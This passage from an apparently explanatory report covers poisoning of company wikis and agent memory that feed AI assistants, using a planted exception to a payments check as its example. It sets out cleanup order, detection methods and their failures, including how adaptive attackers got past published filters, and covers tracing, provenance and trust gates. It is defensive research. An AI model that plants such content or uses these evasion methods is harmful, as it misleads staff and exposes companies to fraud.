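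A second agent is not much of a check either. Shen and colleagues had a reviewing agent look up the rule in the same memory without seeing the first agent's reasoning. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 96% of runs. Excluding withdrawn records from both agents' searches brought that rate to zero. If tags were used to revoke everything by one author, every search would likewise have to exclude the revoked records.

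### Backups and trained models

A backup contains whatever was on the wiki when someone made it, including the exception. The exception has no effect in storage because the assistant does not search backups. But if the company restores the wiki after a server failure months later, the false page returns with everything else. Backups made after the contractor's edit eventually expire, but some organisations keep them for years. Editing old backups is often impractical, and many are deliberately made impossible to change. It is easier to keep a list of corrections and apply it after every restoration, before the indexing software runs.

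Memory systems and indexes need the same treatment. If a company restores an agent's memory from a backup made in June, it also restores any notes the agent took from the payments page before then.

Some companies also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own documents or on past conversations with employees. The exception can then influence the model's weights, and deleting the page does not change them. One sentence among thousands of documents might have no noticeable effect, but if many support conversations repeated it, the model could give the false answer without retrieving anything.

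The most dependable remedy is to discard the fine-tuned model and retrain from the original base model on corrected data. Researchers have methods for making a model forget particular material, but it is hard to prove the material is gone, because a different question may still bring it out. None of the memory experiments described here involved fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed throughout.

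### Removing the exception from the payments page

Suppose the company discovers the false exception in September, after the first bad payment. The order of the clean-up matters because the copies can recreate one another. An agent whose memory has been wiped can read the training notes and store the exception again, and a corrected index can pick it up from an uncorrected document. The following order is inferred from the experiments and has not been tested.

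1. Tell the accounts team to phone the supplier before every change of bank details, and exclude the payments page from the assistant's searches. Pause any agent that edits supplier records or writes to a shared memory. Phone each supplier whose details have changed without a call since March, because more payments may be about to go out.

2. Preserve the evidence before changing anything. Export the page with its full edit history, the contractor's account ID, the assistant's logs and the passages in the index. If the contractor's account still exists in a deactivated state, keep it, since deleting it could remove their name from the history.

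3. Correct the page instead of deleting it. Colleagues may have made genuine edits since March, so take out the exception by hand rather than restoring the old version. Then add a sentence saying that every change of bank details requires a call, without exception. If the page simply disappeared, the assistant would have no true passage to set against a surviving copy of the false one.

4. Find the copies in other documents. The assistant's logs may show which answers drew on the page and who received them, and those people can say whether they reused the text. Search by meaning as well as by exact wording. Each document that turns up may have copies of its own, so repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

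5. Delete the old passages from every index that covered the page or its copies, index the corrected documents and clear stored answers. A company may have several assistants with separate indexes, and correcting one does not correct the others.

6. Clean the memory of every agent that could have read the exception. Include its notes about decisions, such as an entry recording that it changed a supplier's details without a call. If the entries don't show their sources, go back to a memory saved before the contractor's edit.

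7. Add the page and its copies to the list of corrections to apply after any restoration from backup. Identify models trained on the wiki or on the assistant's conversations since March, and retrain or retire them.

8. Test before restarting the agents. Ask the clerk's question in several wordings and from accounts with different permissions, and look at the retrieved passages as well as the answers. A model may give the right answer today with the false passage still in its context. Repeat the test after the next scheduled indexing and again a few weeks later.

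The company can fully verify some of these steps. It can compare the page with an approved text, list the passages in an index it controls, and check that a particular memory entry no longer exists. If an outside vendor runs the index, the company may have to rely on the vendor's assurance and its own test questions.

Paraphrased copies are harder to rule out, because no search can prove that a large shared drive contains no reworded version of the exception. The company also can't inspect files that employees downloaded or sent to suppliers. It can confirm that it has stopped using a fine-tuned model, but not that the exception is gone from the model. If the assistant kept no logs between March and September, the company will not know how many people received the false answer.

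Some of those people may now treat the exception as standard practice. A clerk who has skipped the call for months could pass the exception on to a new colleague or write it into a new page from memory, so correcting the accounts team matters as much as correcting the software.

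## How planted content can be detected, and where detection fails

Malware scanners look for code that matches a known sample, or for behaviour that is rare in legitimate programs, such as encrypting every file on a disk. The false exception on the payments page contains no code and does nothing by itself. It is harmful only because the company never approved it, and a scanner cannot determine that from the wording.

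Detection methods rely on indirect signs, such as hidden text, unusual phrasing, conflict with other documents, odd editing patterns or a sudden change in the assistant's answers. An insider who writes one plausible sentence may leave none of these signs. The company may then find the sentence only by tracing a wrong answer back to its source after someone has acted on it.

### Hidden text and planted instructions

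Text hidden from human readers is the easiest planted content to find. A scanner can extract everything in a file, compare it with what a reader would see, and flag the difference. This catches white text on a white page, zero-size text, HTML comments and zero-width Unicode characters. Legitimate documents also contain hidden text, such as collapsed spreadsheet columns, but it is seldom addressed to an AI system.

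The scanner has to work on the original file, because once Word has stripped the formatting for Copilot, it can no longer detect which words were invisible.

Other scanners use a classifier or a language model to estimate whether each passage contains a command meant for an AI system, hidden or not. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers get past such filters by changing the formatting, script, Unicode characters, word boundaries or language while keeping the meaning. Software can undo some of these disguises by converting all text to a standard form before the scan. Rewording is harder to counter. The delayed commands described earlier also often succeeded against models that resisted immediate ones.

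Runbooks cause a different problem because they consist of instructions. "Stop the backup job before restarting the server" could be correct procedure or sabotage, and a scanner that flagged every command in a runbook would flag nearly the whole document. The payments exception passes both kinds of scan because its text is visible and contains no instructions to the model.

### Text that looks statistically odd

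Some detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a passage of *N* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish scores much higher, so the test can catch planted passages that an attacker has adjusted token by token so that the retriever will select them.

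Detection by perplexity fails badly when a language model wrote the planted text. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUC results for the *PoisonedRAG* texts. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random planted passage a higher score than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. Perplexity gave 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, which means the planted passages usually looked more normal than the genuine ones.

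*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested thresholds based on 1,000 genuine texts. On Natural Questions, a threshold set higher than the scores of 90% of the genuine texts still missed every *PoisonedRAG* passage written without access to the retriever. On HotpotQA, the same rule missed 46% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged 18% of the genuine ones.

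A company could reverse the test and flag text that is unusually predictable. On the figures above, that would raise the AUC to 0.75 and 0.88. But many employees now draft documents with AI, so the test would flag their legitimate pages, and it would miss a sentence that the contractor typed by hand. Mohanty and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates left the attack's success rate unchanged, because a language model had written each planted text separately.

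### Comparison with other documents

Comparing what documents claim is more promising than measuring their style. Patil's RAGShield system does this for numbers in government documents. It extracts each dollar amount or percentage, works out what the number refers to, such as the standard deduction for single filers, and stores it in a register. If a new document gives that deduction as $15,500 and three others give $15,000, RAGShield blocks the new passage.

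Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five US tax publications, using 430 attacks that each changed a number. RAGShield caught all of them, while a filter that compared vectors missed 82%. But the attacks changed only numbers that appeared in at least two passages. Of the 199 distinct claims in the register, 113 (57%) had no second passage to compare. A company wiki may well contain even less repetition than official tax guides.

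The test also doesn't show how often RAGShield raises false alarms. Patil found none in 100 random Wikipedia passages, but those passages contained no government figures for RAGShield to check. A fairer test would include genuine updates, which also contradict older documents.

A language model can check statements without numbers for contradictions. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes a filter that finds contradictory pairs among the retrieved passages and keeps the largest set without contradictions. If the company's fraud guide and training notes both require a call for every change, this filter could remove the false exception. If the payments page is the only page on the subject, the filter has nothing to compare it with, and the exception stays. Even with several pages, a model may classify a general rule and an exception to it as compatible.

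RobustRAG instead has the model answer from separate groups of passages, then combines the answers by vote. Patil points out that a passage with a changed number is often the only one on its topic, so no other passages can outvote it. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of RobustRAG under attack on 30 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. At the system's best setting, the attack succeeded on only 7% of questions, but the system answered just 37% correctly and needed more than 30 model calls per question.

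Majorities are also unreliable when policies change. When a company publishes a new rule, every page that still states the old one contradicts it. A filter that keeps the largest agreeing group would remove the correct page until someone updated the others.

### Filters on retrieved passages

Many defences published in 2025 and 2026 check passages after retrieval and before the model reads them, so they examine only a few passages per question instead of the whole wiki. But the planted passage is already in the knowledge source by then, as Zhurekbay and colleagues note, so the filter has to catch it each time the system retrieves it.

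Munir and colleagues' own filter, TRIS, combines three checks. The clustering check converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, groups them and keeps the largest group. The opening-words check removes passages that begin by repeating the question. The memory check generates an answer from a language model without any documents, then removes passages that clearly contradict that answer.

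With five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages, clustering and the opening-words check together cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The opening-words check alone cut it to 4% on Natural Questions, so most of the protection there came from recognising the copied question at the start of each *PoisonedRAG* text. An insider planting a page does not need to copy the question into it.

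The clustering check works well only when the system retrieves enough passages. When it retrieved only five, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions despite TRIS. With ten or more, the success rate fell to 3% or 4%.

The memory check, like AstuteRAG's comparison, can't help with facts the model never learned. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time and removed nothing. Abstaining is safer than deleting genuine pages at random, but it leaves the false exception in place.

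Mohanty and colleagues' filter, TriShieldRAG, screens documents before they enter the index, ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and compares answers from models made by three companies. On Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* texts from 79% to 1%.

The researchers then removed the copied question and gave each planted document a plausible title, without changing the false claim. All 500 documents they tested passed the initial screening. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

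Comparing three models did not help because all three read the same planted passages. Agreement among them reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack was succeeding on almost 99% of questions. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later checks to work as long as less than half of the retrieved text was planted, but on Natural Questions the limit was about 21%. The attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one in five passages was planted, and on 42% when two in five were.

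These results show how much a filter's score can depend on the attacker's ignorance of it.

| Defence | Measure | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who adapts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGShield | Changed numbers caught | 100% | 69% |
| TRIS, without memory check | Attack success, Natural Questions | 67% cut to 3% | 45% cut to 32% |
| TRIS, with memory check | Attack success, Natural Questions | 67% cut to 9% | 45% cut to 15% |
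| TriShieldRAG | Attack success, Natural Questions | 79% cut to 1% | 56% undefended, 62% defended |

Patil tried seven ways of disguising a number from RAGShield, such as spelling it out in words. Three worked, each because the software failed to recognise the number. For TRIS, the attacker reworded the question at the start of each planted text. The memory check then halved the attack's success rate but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knew which second embedding model TRIS used, so 15% is not an upper limit.

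Knowing the defence does not always help the attacker much. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o rewrote planted documents to fit within the filter's known thresholds. When the attacker could make ten attempts per question instead of five, more documents passed the filter, but the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. The extra documents may have mostly been for questions that the attack had already affected.

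*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that attacks designed to evade its defence did no better than the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because in one batch of tests only one of the three evasive attacks was tested against the layer it was meant to evade, and another could produce planted text for just 32 of the 72 target items.

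The RAGuard filter retrieves extra passages and uses perplexity and similarity to remove suspicious ones, according to Xu and colleagues. AV Filter removes passages that receive an abnormally large share of the model's attention. Xu and colleagues argue that many such filters assume planted text is odd, poorly supported or easy to separate from the rest, although newer attacks produce fluent text that fits its surroundings. They also found that few researchers test their defences against attackers who know about them. This is a serious omission for insider threats because a contractor on the search project might know exactly which filter the company uses.

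### Monitoring how authors edit

Monitoring software can examine the author's behaviour instead of the text. It records how many pages each person usually edits, on which subjects and at what hours, and raises an alarm when that pattern changes. A compromised insider who logs in at night and rewrites 40 pages in an unfamiliar department should stand out. The payments contractor would probably not, having made only one edit, on a page connected with the job, presumably during working hours.

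Leavers are especially hard to monitor by edit volume. Colleagues often ask them to write down everything they know before they go, so an honest leaver may edit more pages in the last fortnight than in the previous year. An alarm would flag the people who write the most thorough handover notes and miss the contractor.

Watching for particular changes, whoever makes them, may work better. A company could flag any edit that adds an exception to a payment check, changes a supplier's phone number or raises an approval limit. Someone who knows the rule could then review the edit within days, while the contractor is still there to explain it. But this only works if software recognises the change. It can easily detect a new phone number, but it might miss an exception that the contractor has phrased as a clarification.

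Timing can also reveal a planted edit. RAGShield includes a calendar of when US agencies normally update their figures and flags changes made at other times. In a test with 100 attacks, the calendar alone caught 22, mostly those that replaced current values with last year's. An insider who waited for the annual update would avoid detection by the calendar, and many company rules have no fixed update schedule.

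### Fixed test questions

A company can also monitor the assistant's answers by writing a set of questions with approved answers, asking the assistant those questions every night, and raising an alarm when an answer changes. Suppose one of the questions is whether any change of bank details can go ahead without a call. If the assistant retrieved and followed the new exception, its answer would change in March, within a day or so of the contractor's edit and six months before the clerk asks. The company could also use the date of the change to work out which recent edits to examine.

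The company has to choose the questions carefully, because random ones are very unlikely to activate dormant content. The people responsible for each policy should supply the approved answers. If the company instead used the assistant's answers from the first night, any false statement already in the wiki would become part of the standard.

Answers also change for harmless reasons. Munir and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 vary its output even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A second model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but some variation in meaning will remain. If 1% of answers changed at random each night, 300 questions would produce three false alarms a night. Asking each failed question again would cut this to about one a month, if the two results were independent. A new language model or a genuine change of policy would set off many alarms at once, and a false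 statement planted that week could go unnoticed among them.

Comparing the retrieved passages as well as the answers helps detect planted content. If a newly edited passage appears in the results for a sensitive question, someone can read it even if the assistant still answers correctly. This also catches a false statement that doesn't affect the model's answers today but might after an upgrade.

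An insider who knows the test questions can write an exception that none of them covers, so the company should limit who can read the questions. It should limit even more strictly who can change the approved answers, because an insider with that permission could make a false answer count as correct.

### Sabotage, error and outdated pages

Detecting that a statement is false doesn't show why it is false. Korn used the same plain false passages to represent both a simple attack and the ordinary faults of a company's documents, such as wrong entries and outdated policies. That was reasonable, because the model receives the same words in either case. One of Patil's attacks resembles an ordinary fault even more closely, because it replaces a current tax figure with last year's, which is what a page contains if nobody has updated it.

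Evidence of intent has to come from outside the text. In the case of the payments page, an investigator could ask whether the contractor had recently attended a meeting about the rule, whether anyone had discussed an exception, and who controls the account that received the money. The account is by far the strongest evidence, but it becomes available only after a payment.

Companies should therefore treat most alarms as possible honest mistakes. The person responsible for the policy can correct the page at once and keep the old version, without accusing anyone. There is more reason to investigate if the same author has made several errors that all weaken payment checks, or if the original author quietly undoes a correction. A company that treated every wrong sentence as sabotage would mostly accuse honest people, and employees might stop writing things down.

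### Four planted pages among 200,000

Sabotage is so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 200,000 pages, of which four contain planted content. Its detector catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it finds 3.6 of the four, and it also flags about 2,000 innocent pages. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9\times 4}{0.9\times 4+0.01\times 199{,}996}=\frac{3.6}{2{,}003.56}\approx 0.0018$$

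or about 0.2%. At ten minutes per page, checking every alarm would take more than eight working weeks. The reviewers would also need to know each policy well enough to recognise a false sentence, or they would pass the planted pages as well.

Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged at most about one page in 55,000. Few of the experiments described here used enough genuine passages to measure a rate that low. Catching all four planted pages instead of 3.6 would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

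Requiring two detectors to agree removes many false alarms only if the detectors make different mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would flag about 3.2 planted pages and 20 innocent ones, so 14% of the alarms would be real. But detectors often make the same mistakes, as TriShieldRAG's did, because they look at the same text. Scanning fewer pages, such as those that a leaver recently edited, raises the share of real alarms more reliably if planted content is more common among those pages.

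The calculation also assumes that the other 199,996 pages are correct. If 4,000 of them contained honest errors and the detector caught 90% of those too, it would raise roughly 5,600 alarms, and only about one in 1,500 would be sabotage. But the 3,600 honest errors would be worth fixing. A company can more easily justify the cost of such a detector if it uses it mainly to improve its documents, with finding sabotage as an added benefit.

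### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Planted content is much easier to find once someone knows that an answer was wrong, because the investigator then has a question, a false answer and a short list of passages that could have caused it. RAGForensics, the system from Zhang and colleagues' traceback study, first retrieves the five passages closest to the question. A language model then checks whether each passage supports the false answer to that question, regardless of whether the answer is true. The system sets aside the flagged passages, retrieves replacements, and repeats the check until it has five passages that do not support the false answer.

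The researchers tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. They also tested attackers who knew the method and added either the correct answer or a claim that the text would lead to it. Accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 100%, and the method missed at most 4.7% of planted passages.

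Asking the assistant which passages it had used was less reliable. This method missed 17% to 33% of the planted false statements, although at most 1.6% of the planted instructions. The sources an assistant names in its answer are therefore a useful lead, but they may not include the passage that caused the error.

RAGOrigin, a later system from many of the same researchers, searches further down the ranking, because a planted passage in sixth place can move up when someone deletes one above it. As *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes, the system gives each passage a score that averages three measures: its similarity to the question, how well it lets a model predict the question, and how likely the false answer is given the passage. It then splits the passages into two groups by score and labels the higher group as planted. This split always produces a higher group,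 so RAGOrigin would label some passages as planted even if none were.

Both studies normally used five planted texts per question, each a separate passage. But on the payments page, the false exception shares a passage with the genuine rule, so flagging that passage would not show which sentence to remove. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, which narrows the search to the exact span of characters that best explains the wrong answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists other methods that work on parts of the context, including ContextCite, which identifies the parts that support a given statement.

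Some tracing methods can run before anyone reports a problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present one called TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with a fixed phrase, *y*:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big\rVert_2$$

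Here *x_i* is the vector for token *i*. A large value means a small change to that token would noticeably change the model's prediction. TRACE picks out the most influential words in each passage and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across passages. These words often include the attacker's false answer, so they can also show what the attacker wanted the assistant to say.

At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary searches. A company whose employees ask 20,000 questions a month would get about 2,600 false alarms. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of legitimate passages that agreed with one another, because such passages also repeat the same words. Chen and colleagues warn about the base-rate problem and recommend TRACE only for initial screening. They also say it was not tested on single planted documents, such as the payments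 page. TRACE requires access to the model's internal values, so a company that rents a closed model generally could not run it.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the knowledge source as it is on the day of the investigation, so they can't find planted text that someone has already corrected or deleted. In that case, the company depends on what the assistant logged when it answered.

| Log entry | Why an investigator needs it |
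|---|---|
| Question, full answer and time | To know exactly what to trace |
| User account and its permissions at the time | Another account may retrieve different passages |
| Full text of every retrieved passage, with document ID and version | A link may be dead, or the page may have changed since |
| Order and scores of the passages | To see which passages ranked highest; RAGCharacter also needs them |
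| Model, system prompt and index version | To repeat the question under the same conditions |
| Agent actions and memory entries used | To find changes that no employee read about |

Logs from September would be enough to trace the clerk's answer, but not to find everyone who had received the same answer since March. The logs contain confidential text from many documents, so access to them needs to be controlled as carefully as access to the documents.

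Finding an influential passage does not prove that it was planted. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the passages that RAGForensics flags and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it. If it disappears, a document probably caused it, but removing an honest mistake would have the same effect. The trace can also end at a copy. If the assistant answered the clerk from the training notes, the log would identify the colleague who pasted the exception there in good faith, and the investigator would have to trace it back to the payments page.

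Tracing also relies on honest reports. The RAGOrigin study assumes that users report only answers that are wrong. An insider could report a correct answer as false so that the company traces it to a genuine policy page and removes that page. Before deleting anything, the investigator should check the reported answer with someone who knows the policy and has no connection with the report.

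## Recording who wrote what, and using the record when the assistant answers

An investigator who has traced a wrong answer to the payments page still has to find out who wrote the exception, whether anyone approved it, and what else its author wrote. A provenance record holds this information. The assistant's software can also use the record earlier, to choose which passages the model reads or to block an action. This requires the record to stay attached to the text from the wiki to the answer, but the two are often separated along the way.

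### Seven fields and where they disappear

The table shows a useful record for the contractor's exception, assuming that adding the exception created version 15 of the page. The last column is mostly inferred from how wikis and search indexes work.

| Field | Entry for the exception | Where it usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The contractor's name | Chunking (cutting pages into passages), when one passage mixes several people's sentences |
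| Account | A permanent account ID | Indexing, unless developers add a field for it |
| Employment status at writing | Contractor, leaving in March | Before chunking, because the personnel system holds it and the wiki does not |
| Time | Date and minute of the edit | Chunking, when each passage takes the page's latest date |
| Approver | None | Indexing, if the wiki records approvals at all |
| Version | 15 | Indexing, which often keeps only the current text |
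| Source of copied text | None here, but the assistant's answer for the copy in the training notes | Copying and summarising |

A wiki's edit history links each change to an account, but indexing software normally reads only the current version of a page and gives every passage that page's title, link and date. If a colleague corrects a phone number in July, that colleague may appear as the latest editor of both the genuine rule and the exception. To record who wrote each sentence, the software would have to look it up in the edit history before splitting the page into passages.

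The index keeps only the fields that its developers chose. Training data loses information in a similar way. Xue (2026) notes in *OriginBlame* that two widely used tools turn documents into packed token files that mark where each document ends but not who wrote it.

When an agent summarises a page into a memory note, the agent becomes the note's author, so a stranger's text can pass for the agent's own. Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*.

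When the model answers a question, it usually receives the text without these fields, and it can also name the wrong source. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 users put about 4,000 questions to an assistant. The assistant sometimes invented links or cited a real document that did not contain the claim.

In the proposed remedy, a model copies relevant passages word for word. Ordinary software compares each passage with the document it supposedly came from, and keeps it whole if more than 70% of its five-word sequences appear there. If none of them appear there, the software looks for the true source among the other retrieved documents, and drops the passage if it finds no match. A second model call writes the answer from the passages that remain.

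On about 500 questions from the pilot, 18% to 54% of answers from simpler prompting methods cited documents that the system had never retrieved, while none of the new method's answers did. With the new method, 77% to 93% of answers cited at least one source that experts had chosen, up from 47% to 73%. The method repairs the link between answer and source, which every later use of provenance depends on. However, it would cite the payments page just as accurately in an answer that repeated the false exception.

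*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a design proposal for governing company AI, applies the same thinking to agent memory. Every entry would have a known origin, a version and an expiry date, so that staff could correct it or roll it back.

### Signing text when it enters the store

A provenance record also has to be hard to forge. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, protects agent memory with a keyed hash, a short code that software computes from a text and a secret key. When an entry arrives by the approved route, a server computes its tag:

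$$\tau_i=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i\,\Vert\,\text{session}_i\,\Vert\,\text{time}_i)$$

Here *K* is a key that only the server holds, and ∥ joins the items end to end. When the software retrieves an entry, it recomputes the tag and discards the entry if the stored tag does not match. Changing one character of the entry changes the tag, and an attacker without the key has practically no chance of guessing the new one.

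Sharma tested this on 15 scenarios about an invented company's policies, such as expense limits. Attackers who wrote directly to the database, bypassing the server, got the assistant to give their false answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios without a defence and in none with signing. With a filter that looked for suspicious words and unusual text, the attacks still succeeded in at least 87% of scenarios.

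When the attackers were legitimate users, however, the server signed their false entries like everyone else's, and the attacks succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios. The central objection to provenance as a defence against insiders is that an insider's page passes every origin check because its origin is legitimate.

A signature may not identify the right person. Sharma's tag covers a session number, not a name, so the company also needs a log linking sessions to accounts. With personal signing keys, the record would identify the key's owner. But the programmer in the CERT cases submitted sabotaged code from his boss's computer, and with personal keys he might have signed it in his boss's name.

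To limit what legitimate users can do, Sharma adds random sampling. The system retrieves *m* candidate entries, draws *k* of them at random and answers from those. It does this five times and takes the majority verdict. If *t* of the candidates are planted, the chance that one draw avoids all of them is

$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With one planted entry among 20 candidates, a draw of five has a 75% chance of leaving it out. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is then about 10.4%, which is the highest success rate the attack can reach if the draws work as described. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

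The protection weakens quickly when there are few genuine entries or many planted ones. With ten genuine entries, one planted entry succeeded in 38% of trials and three succeeded in 93%. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one.

The vote relies on a second model that labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. A company's real questions don't come with known correct and false answers, as Sharma's scenarios did, so the company would have to group answers by meaning instead. On the payments page, the exception and the genuine rule are in the same passage, so a draw that leaves out one also leaves out the other. The assistant might then say it doesn't know, which is safer than telling the clerk not to call.

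Signing also requires upkeep. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every earlier entry. A company could hardly discard its wiki that often, so it would have to sign the old pages again, including any planted ones.

### Finding and withdrawing one person's text

Provenance lets a company find one person's content, separate it from everyone else's, and revoke it, even though it can't certify that the content is true. Once the company discovers the exception in September, it can use a complete record to list the contractor's other edits. Reviewers can read those edits instead of the whole wiki, and the assistant can ignore the edits until the review is finished.

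OriginBlame shows what this requires, although Xue built it for training data. It keeps three linked sets of records:

- an entry for each author;
- an entry for each source section, listing its authors;
- an entry for each line of the finished data, identified by a hash and linked to the sections it came from.

An administrator revokes an author by changing one field in that author's entry. Later queries follow the links from author to sections to lines and leave out every line they reach. The text stays in the files until the administrator runs a separate purge command, and resetting the field reverses the revocation. This suits an investigation of someone who has left, because most of what they wrote is probably honest.

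Xue tested the system on Chinese Wikipedia. In a set of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. Without author records, Xue would have had to discard all 10,000 to remove that person's work. The author records helped little with a software bot that had edited 80% of the pages. In a set of about 220,000 records, revoking an author took 22 milliseconds.

But each of those 99 records came from a page with several authors, so the revocation also removed other people's text. Revoking the contractor's text this way would withdraw the genuine payments rule along with the exception. A wiki therefore needs to record who wrote each sentence, as version-control systems already do for each line of code. Across 1,000 files from the Linux operating system, deleting every file that Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, had contributed to would have removed nine times as many lines as deleting only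 his own.

Revocation also covers only the lines that the record links to the revoked source. OriginBlame cannot add provenance to an existing dataset, and it links each line only to its direct source. If a clerk pasted the exception into the training notes, the record would list the clerk as the source, and revoking the contractor would miss the copy.

When someone edits a line, its hash no longer matches, so OriginBlame looks for a similar older line and gives the new one the same authors. After Xue edited 10% of the lines, deleted 5% and added 5%, hashes and similarity together recovered 96% to 98% of the links. But matching by similarity would be dangerous on a company wiki, because changing a figure in a passage barely moves its vector, as the tax-deduction test described earlier showed. The software would therefore credit an insider's false figure to the colleague who wrote the original.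 A company should take authorship from the edit history and never infer it from similarity.

Finding the lines does not remove their influence on a model that has already trained on them. Xue fine-tuned a small model and then tried to make it forget three contributors' records. Given part of each answer it was meant to forget, the model could still complete 50% to 88% of those answers, compared with 76% before the attempt.

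### Using approval to choose what the assistant reads

A company can use these records before an incident happens. The simplest rule ranks approved passages above unapproved ones. Ranking does little when the payments page is the only one on its subject. For sensitive subjects, leaving unapproved text out of the index is safer.

The approval has to apply to a specific version, not to the page as a whole. Suppose the finance manager approved version 14 of the payments page, and the contractor's exception created version 15. If the index keeps version 14 until somebody approves the change, the clerk gets the right answer in September. If the approval belongs to the page, it also covers the exception, and the clerk sees a false statement marked as approved. The stricter rule delays urgent corrections, because they also have to wait for an approver, and it fails if the approver doesn't read the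 change.

*D-RAG*, by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, applies provenance controls to the whole collection by replacing the central database with a design based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants cannot rewrite unnoticed. In *Blockchain Based Privacy Preserving Framework for Distributed RAG*, a related description of the design, experts in each field must verify new data before it enters that field's database. The ledger can show that experts approved a text, but they may have approved it in error.

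The double-blind review hides who proposed the data and who checked it. This may help experts judge a text on its merits, but it conflicts with author-level revocation, because a company cannot withdraw everything written by someone who has left if the system conceals who wrote it. A single company could get much of the same protection from an append-only log, run by a separate team, that names authors and reviewers.

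Another design, presented in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025), scores sources by reliability and protects the scores with a blockchain. This seems better suited to outside data providers than to employees or contractors, because a contractor who had written accurate pages for a year would still have an excellent score on the day they made a false edit.

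The assistant can also show the record to the person asking. A clerk who saw "added by a contractor in March, never reviewed" beside the exception would have a reason to check it. The label should name whoever wrote the sentence, because the page's current owner may be a manager who inherited the page. None of the studies described here tested whether employees act on such labels.

A label is even less dependable when a model reads it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models could detect contradictions in retrieved text and still act on the poisoned claims. Their defence controls how information flows through the system, and it cut attack success by 92.4% across five datasets compared with no defence. Where a wrong action would do serious harm, the rule should therefore run in ordinary software outside the model.

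### Keeping unapproved text away from payments

Information-flow control is an old technique in computer security. Software labels data by how far the system trusts it, then limits what the less trusted data can influence. Louck applies it to agent memory in three steps:

1. When an item enters memory, the software labels it by the channel it came through, never by its wording. Items from users and trusted tools can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform an answer, and outside material cannot support an action.

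2. Anything made from several items takes the label of the least trusted one. A summary of an outside web page therefore stays untrusted, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

3. Before a payment, a settings change or a data transfer, a gate checks where the critical value came from, such as the account number. If untrusted material supplied it, the action goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once, and changing the account number or amount cancels it.

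Louck compared this gate with other defences on eight models. The laundered attacks in the table hid their origin behind the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeated the text, or several planted items that agreed with one another.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
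| Tracking what each item derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's gate | 0% | 0% |

The gate blocked all 192 attempts by each route and allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. Without the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% in a separate test.

The zeros follow from the design, because a fixed rule blocks any action that lacks the required support. Louck also proved the rule sound by checking every reachable state of a small formal model. Both results assume that the labels are correct and the confirming sources are honest. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

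The labels are the weak point against an insider. Suppose the company's agent can edit supplier records, and the contractor's email arrives in September with a new account number. Under this rule, the outcome depends on how the number reaches the agent.

| How the agent gets the account number | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the email itself | Outside material | Held until two sources confirm it or the clerk authorises it |
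| The clerk pastes it into a request | User | Allowed |
| It finds the number on a wiki page that the company treats as a trusted source | Trusted tool | Allowed |
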